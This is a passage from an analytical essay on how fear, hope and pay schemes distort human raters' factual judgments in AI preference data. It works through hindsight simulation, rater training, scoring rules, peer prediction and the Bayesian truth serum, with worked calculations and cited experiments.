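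Not telling raters how their ratings will be used is harder to justify. Secrecy could help, since people change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note. But that finding doesn't show that secrecy makes the answers more accurate. Secrecy also conflicts with asking raters for consent. Nvidia's suppliers got every rater's consent to use the HelpSteer3-Preference data for training models, which they could hardly have done without mentioning the training. A milder option is to tell raters how little depends on any single rating. Google's guidance does roughly this. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands YMYL Guidelines To Cover Election & Civic Content* reports that individual ratings don't directly change search rankings.

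Giving raters a reliable source has the clearest rationale, because it reduces the uncertainty that lets fear or hope affect their verdicts. When a rater's credence in a claim is 0.85, her verdict depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If she can read the packet, her credence might rise to 0.99, and she would say "true" even if wrongly saying so were nine times as bad as wrongly saying "not true". If the packet gave a different figure, she would say "not true" even if the two mistakes were equally bad.

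Letting raters look things up is a weaker safeguard. Nvidia let the HelpSteer3-Preference raters check facts with a search engine, forbade them to use chatbots, and required a relevant degree for scientific and technical questions. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to check facts online, but those raters missed most of the errors. Sparrow's raters saw evidence alongside its answers, so they didn't have to search for it. But the evidence is less useful as a check if the model that wrote the answer also selected the evidence.

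Agreement between raters is a poor substitute for any of these measures. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed too much. This removes careless ratings and misreadings, but not bias from a fear that all the raters share. If most of the raters are frightened, it may discard the rating of someone who isn't.

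### Rating an answer after its consequences

Raters usually judge advice before anyone has followed it. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows raters a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. They applied the method to AI systems acting as consultants, in simulations of three tasks and in experiments with people. They report that the resulting models gave significantly more useful advice than models trained on immediate feedback, and that users remained highly satisfied.

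The rater might read that the man with the fever took the dose in answer A and felt better, or that he ended up in hospital. She no longer has to imagine the danger to him, and she learns something about the dose that she couldn't have worked out herself. If he ended up in hospital, the answer's pleasant tone should also impress her less.

A single outcome can mislead her, though. If a wrong dose harmed one person in ten, nine in ten simulated outcomes would end well, and a rater who saw only one would usually approve the wrong answer. Showing her a hundred outcomes, or the overall rate of harm, would solve this problem. A more basic problem is that whoever produces the simulation must already know how dangerous the dose is. If a language model produces it and shares the mistake in answer A, the simulated man will recover and the rater will approve. Liang and colleagues acknowledge a related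 limit, that a simple simulation may not capture the consequences of complicated events with many stages.

Hindsight also helps raters judge whether advice was good, but it doesn't isolate their judgment of whether the facts were right. Suppose the man follows answer B, asks a pharmacist and recovers. The rater learns that B was good advice, but not whether A's figure was right.

### Teaching raters to follow a rule

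If raters can learn to apply a rule, a developer could teach them to judge accuracy and ignore everything else. The best evidence that training can change how people express preferences comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who used clips of a vehicle on a grid. In one example, the vehicle lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its goal.

Besides changing the question, the researchers tried two stronger methods of getting people to choose by either the points gained so far or the quality of the vehicle's decisions. They showed some participants the relevant totals and trained others in the rule they were supposed to follow. Both methods brought people's choices close to whichever rule was intended. Participants had learned a different way of turning what they wanted for the vehicle into a choice, though what they wanted had not changed.

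The researchers point out that showing people the calculated totals is impractical because it requires the information that the ratings are supposed to supply. In the painkiller case, it would mean telling the rater whether the figure was correct. Training is practical, but when participants trained on one kind of task had to apply the rule to a new one, their choices followed neither rule. The researchers suspect that the combination of training and a new task was too tiring.

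A developer might therefore be able to teach raters to judge a medical claim as if nobody would act on it, but would probably have to train them on medical claims rather than film trivia. Even a rater who followed the instruction perfectly would still remember the dose only vaguely. The grid experiments tested whether people followed a rule and did not test whether they could resist fear or recognize a false claim.

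### Can one judge the facts alone?

All these methods assume that a rater can answer the factual question without answering a practical one, but there are good reasons to doubt this. HelpSteer2's scale for correctness distinguishes answers with no false information from those with "minor hallucinations", but which errors are minor depends on what the answer is for. A 10% error hardly matters in a film's running time but might in a dose. Which missing details were "necessary" also depends on the answer's purpose. The rater must also decide when to stop checking, and Rudner would say that this depends on how serious a mistake would be.

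Potential harm can be difficult to rate because it depends on how an output is used. The same toxic text might do damage in a customer's chatbot but be useful for training a system that detects toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced their question about potential harm with narrower ones, such as whether an output contained violent content or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

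But the example also suggests a reply, because the maximum dose of a painkiller is the same in a quiz and in a sickroom, even though the harm a text does depends on how it is used. Practical concerns are a legitimate basis for choosing which claims to check, how precise they need to be and how long to work on them. Once those choices are made and the claim is definite, the rater can estimate its probability without deciding what anyone should do about it. The developer could make the choices beforehand, for example by asking for the probability that the stated dose is within 5% of the one in an official leaflet.

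Asking raters to judge accuracy separately from the stakes works less well for claims with words like "safe", "reliable" or "large", which have no definite meaning until someone specifies a purpose. A rater asked whether a dose is safe has to consider who will take it and how much risk is acceptable. For such claims, the developer can replace the word with something measurable or accept that the answer will depend partly on practical considerations. Even when a claim is definite, a rater who can set the stakes aside may not do so.

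## Paying raters for truthful answers

A developer could pay raters to ignore the stakes when judging what is true. Prior and colleagues reduced partisan bias by paying survey respondents a dollar or two for each correct answer. They could do this because they had an answer key. Rating work seldom comes with one, so employers usually pay raters on some other basis.

### What ordinary pay rewards

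Some raters earn a fixed sum per comparison. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence per pair. At that rate, a rater who decides in two minutes earns £18 an hour, while one who spends six minutes checking a claim, such as a dose, earns £6. An hourly wage removes the reward for rushing but doesn't reward checking.

Employers therefore check some of the work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods: experts or AI systems review a sample, the employer slips in items with known answers, or the employer measures how often raters agree with one another. A rater whose pay depends on one of these checks has a reason to do whatever passes it.

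| Arrangement | What earns the rater most | When that favours a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per comparison | Working fast | When the truth is obvious at a glance |
| Bonus for agreeing with other raters | Predicting what they will say | When she expects most of them to be right, and they are |
| Bonus for agreeing with an expert | Predicting what the expert will say | When the expert is right |
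| Bonus on items with known answers | Matching the employer's answer key | When the key is right and she can't tell which items are tests |

Raising pay without changing how it is structured may not improve the work. In two experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2009, Mason and Watts found that people did more work for higher pay, but not better work. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. But a quota, which pays for finishing a set amount of work, led to better work for less money than an equivalent payment per item.

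In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues report randomized experiments on the same marketplace, where they found that bonuses for quality help with some tasks and not others. They suggest that bonuses help only when people can do the task better by trying harder. Similarly, Engelmann's team found that larger bonuses reduced wishful thinking only when participants could collect more information.

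### A rule that rewards honest probabilities

To pay for truth, the developer has to find out at some point whether the claim is true. Let x be 1 if A's figure turns out to be correct and 0 if it doesn't. The rater reports a probability q and loses k(q − x)² from a bonus, where k is the most she can lose. This is the quadratic scoring rule. If her credence is p, her expected loss is

k[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

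Multiplying out the brackets gives k(p − 2pq + q²), which equals

k(q − p)² + kp(1 − p)

The second term depends only on her uncertainty, so her choice of q doesn't affect it. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting her credence. If k is $1 and her credence is 0.85, she expects to lose 12.75 cents by reporting 0.85 and 13.75 cents by reporting 0.75.

Squaring the error is essential. If she lost k|q − x| instead, her expected loss would be k[p + q(1 − 2p)]. Whenever her credence p is above 0.5, this loss falls as q rises, so she would do best to report complete certainty.

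The rule also gives her a reason to check. If reading the packet would settle the matter, it would save her 12.75 cents on average.

Now suppose she has taken this dose for years and would like the developer to accept the figure. Say she gains v × q, so that a higher report is worth more to her. She then wants to minimize

k(q − p)² − vq

The slope of this expression is 2k(q − p) − v, and setting it to zero gives

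q = p + v/(2k)

up to a maximum of 1. With k at $1 and v at $0.20, her report is 0.10 too high, so a credence of 0.85 becomes a report of 0.95. A rater who fears for the man with the fever may want the developer to reject the figure. Her v is negative, and with a fear of the same strength she reports 0.75.

Payment therefore reduces the distortion but does not eliminate it. Doubling k halves the error, and reducing the error to 0.01 would require a k of $10. Strong feelings can easily outweigh a small bonus. If keeping the figure away from patients were worth $5 to her, her best choice under the $1 rule would be to report a probability of zero.

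A cut-off makes the problem worse. Suppose the developer accepts any claim with a reported probability of at least 0.9, and acceptance is worth 20 cents to the rater. If her credence is p, reporting 0.9 instead costs her k(0.9 − p)². With k at $1, raising the report to 0.9 is therefore worthwhile for anyone with a credence between about 0.45 and 0.9. The developer has good reason to keep the cut-off secret.

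Checking every claim would be expensive. The developer could check one in twenty at random, but k would then have to be $20 on the checked claims to give the same incentive. Also, x records only the verdict of the developer's source, so a rater who distrusts the source would earn the most on average by reporting the probability that the source will call the claim true. Rathje's participants could similarly have earned money by guessing the fact-checkers' verdicts.

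Finally, the rule rewards her for reporting whatever credence she has. If hope has already raised it from 0.7 to 0.85, her best report is 0.85.

### When people can see the payoffs

The derivation assumes that a rater cares only about her average earnings. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer a report closer to 0.5, because she loses a similar amount whichever way the claim turns out. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, propose that a smaller error should increase her chance of winning a fixed prize, rather than the amount she earns. She should want the best chance of the prize whatever her attitude to risk.

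In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people report honestly under this rule. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn. The researchers told them the chance that the computer had selected the red one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) and asked them to report it, so the honest answer was on the screen. A student who reported a chance of q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue.

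The researchers told all the students that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but varied what else they told each group of about 60. A report counted as false if it differed at all from the stated chance.

| What students learned besides "accuracy is best" | False reports | False reports when the stated chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% |
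| How the draw for the prize works, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The chances of winning for each report, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| The chances of winning for each report, without the calculator | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Explaining the payoffs in detail nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and many of the additional false reports were closer to 50% than the true probability was. The numbers on the screen help explain why. If the chance of red is 80%, a student who reports 0.8 wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue. If she reports 0.7, she wins 91% and 51% of the time. This lowers her overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue. But it can look like an improvement, since she loses only 5 percentage points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. The overall loss is also so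 small that she has little reason to avoid it.

Withholding the payoff details may not work for long. Another group started without the details but saw after each round how their reports had affected their chance of winning. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Raters who receive regular pay statements could learn in the same way. In a separate online experiment, the ordinary quadratic rule also produced more false reports when people saw the payoffs (39.2%) than when they didn't (25.6%). *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards 50%, but it re-analyses the original data rather than testing new people.

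The experiment compared people who knew the payoffs with people who didn't, and everyone could win the same prize, so it doesn't show that paying for accuracy is worse than not paying. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rules of this kind did better than unpaid questions. But according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a more recent comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon suggests that the theoretical advantages of such rules over simply asking people online do not always lead to better data.

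Pulling raters' answers towards the middle can hide differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of how confident men and women are of winning a contest in adding numbers. When participants weren't given details of the payoffs, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When participants were given the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. An experiment on stakes that paid raters this way could likewise miss a real difference between frightened and calm raters.

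They suggest asking a coarser question, such as whether a probability is above a certain level, with a starker reward. For the painkiller, the developer could ask whether the rater is more than 90% sure of the figure. If "yes" earned 1 cent when the figure was right and cost 9 cents when it was wrong, and "no" paid nothing, answering "yes" would be worthwhile only if she was more than 90% sure. She would compare two options instead of a hundred.

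### Paying for agreement

If nobody has an answer key, an employer may offer a bonus for matching the majority. Suppose a rater has read the packet and knows that A's figure is wrong, but thinks there is a 70% chance that most of the others, who rely on memory, will call it true. With a 10-cent bonus, "true" earns her 7 cents on average and "not true" earns her 3, so answering honestly costs her 4 cents. If she and others like her call the figure true anyway, the employer sees a panel in full agreement.

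The same bonus can spread the effects of fear to calm raters, who have a reason to choose the cautious answer B if they expect the others to choose it. Raters could even collect every bonus without reading anything, for example by all picking the longer answer every time.

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a more careful way to compare a rater with her colleagues. The developer uses one rater's report to calculate how likely another rater is to give a particular report, then scores that probability with a scoring rule such as the quadratic rule.

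An example shows how this differs from a bonus for agreement. Suppose that 90% of claims are true, and that each rater's impression of a claim, "looks right" or "looks wrong", is correct 80% of the time. If a claim looks wrong to a rater, she still thinks it is 69% likely to be true and 62% likely to look right to a colleague. A bonus for matching that colleague would lead her to say "looks right".

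Under peer prediction, the developer predicts a 62% chance that her colleague will say "looks right" if she reports "looks wrong", and a 78% chance if she reports "looks right". She believes the chance is 62%, so the honest report gives her the better expected score. With k at $1, lying would cost her about 3 cents on average.

For this to work, the developer has to know the 90% and the 80%, and raters have to believe the same figures and expect one another to be honest. Even then, everyone saying "looks right" every time is as stable an arrangement as everyone being honest. In this example, raters lose about 5 cents per claim on average if they all say "looks right", compared with about 19 cents if they are all honest. A rater who honestly says "looks wrong" when everyone else always says "looks right" loses about 15 cents.

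### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the developer to know these background figures. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

log(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose that 30% of raters say "looks wrong" and the average prediction was 20%. "Looks wrong" earns log(1.5), or about 0.41. If the average prediction for "looks right" was 80%, that answer earns log(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13, even though most people gave it.

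The method relies on people's tendency to think that their own opinions and habits are common. Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) quotes an account that uses the example of a man who has had more than 20 recent sexual partners. Even if he lies about it, he will probably think such behaviour is more common than other people think it is. Each person should therefore expect others to underestimate how common his or her true answer is, so the honest answer is the most likely to be surprisingly common.

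In the earlier example, with a large group of honest raters, a rater who thinks a claim looks wrong can expect to score about 0.13 for saying so and −0.31 for saying it looks right. Prelec proves more generally that truthful answers maximize the expected score, even for people who think they hold a minority view.

The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same background beliefs and treats their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A pharmacist who already knows how many laypeople misremember the dose learns nothing about them from her own view, so the proof doesn't cover her. The proof also assumes that the other raters answer honestly.

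Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly by asking people which items, such as brand names, they recognized. Some of the items were invented. People whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognize fewer of these, even when they had a competing incentive to exaggerate. This is good evidence that the method can discourage false claims about oneself. But people usually know whether they recognize a name, whereas a rater may sincerely believe that a wrong dose is correct.

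Neither peer prediction nor the truth serum can correct an error that raters share. If a confident tone makes a false figure look right to almost everyone, or fear makes a true one look wrong, raters can report their judgments honestly and still earn good scores. Prelec designed the serum for questions whose objective truth is unknowable, but the maximum dose of a painkiller is printed in its leaflet, so a developer can score raters against the leaflet instead.

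### Paying for care

Liu and colleagues apply the economics of contracts to preference raters. A company, the principal, hires a rater, the agent, and can't see how carefully she works. In their model, she judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. More care takes more effort, so the company has to find a way to measure care and pay for it.

One way to check raters is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons, but careful people often disagree about preferences. If 60% of people prefer B and the expert is like everyone else, a careful rater agrees with the expert 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while someone flipping a coin agrees 50% of the time. The researchers calculate that on three of four public datasets, an expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to reach a reasonably reliable verdict, even under ideal conditions.

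They propose showing the rater some comparisons twice. The chance that her two answers match is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful people who sometimes change their minds. With δ at 0.02, a rater who is always careful matches herself 99% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of comparisons does so 89% of the time, and a coin-flipper 50%.

The company can then pay a single bonus for passing a set mark, or pay in proportion to the share of matching answers. Under either scheme, it does worse than if it could observe the rater's care directly, because luck affects the rater's pay and a rater who dislikes risk needs compensation for that. In the model, this shortfall shrinks faster under proportional pay as the number of repeated comparisons grows. With four times as many comparisons, it drops to about a quarter under proportional pay but only to slightly less than half under the single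 bonus.

These results come from proofs and simulations, some of which use real preference data, rather than from raters working under the contracts. The value of δ matters a good deal. Ghafouri's team found that people who passed attention checks still contradicted themselves when rating the harm of repeated requests, though the repeats were reworded.

The model rewards quality, meaning care, and Liu and colleagues assume that preference comparisons typically have no true label. A rater earns full pay if she misremembers the dose the same way both times, chooses B twice out of fear, or always picks the longer answer without reading either. If she looks up the dose between the two showings and corrects her mistake, she loses money.

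A search for field tests from 2025 and 2026 found none in which a developer paid preference raters by a scoring rule, peer prediction or the truth serum and compared their answers with the facts. A scoring rule would be the easiest to test. A developer could mix claims it has already checked into ordinary work, some dangerous if wrong and some harmless, and ask raters for a probability on each. Half of the raters would receive a flat fee, and the other half would also earn a bonus based on their accuracy on the checked claims. Within each half, some raters could look things up and others could not. If the bonus improved accuracy only for those who could, it probably worked by paying for research. If it also brought the probabilities for dangerous claims closer to the truth among raters who could not look things up, fear had probably been affecting their answers.
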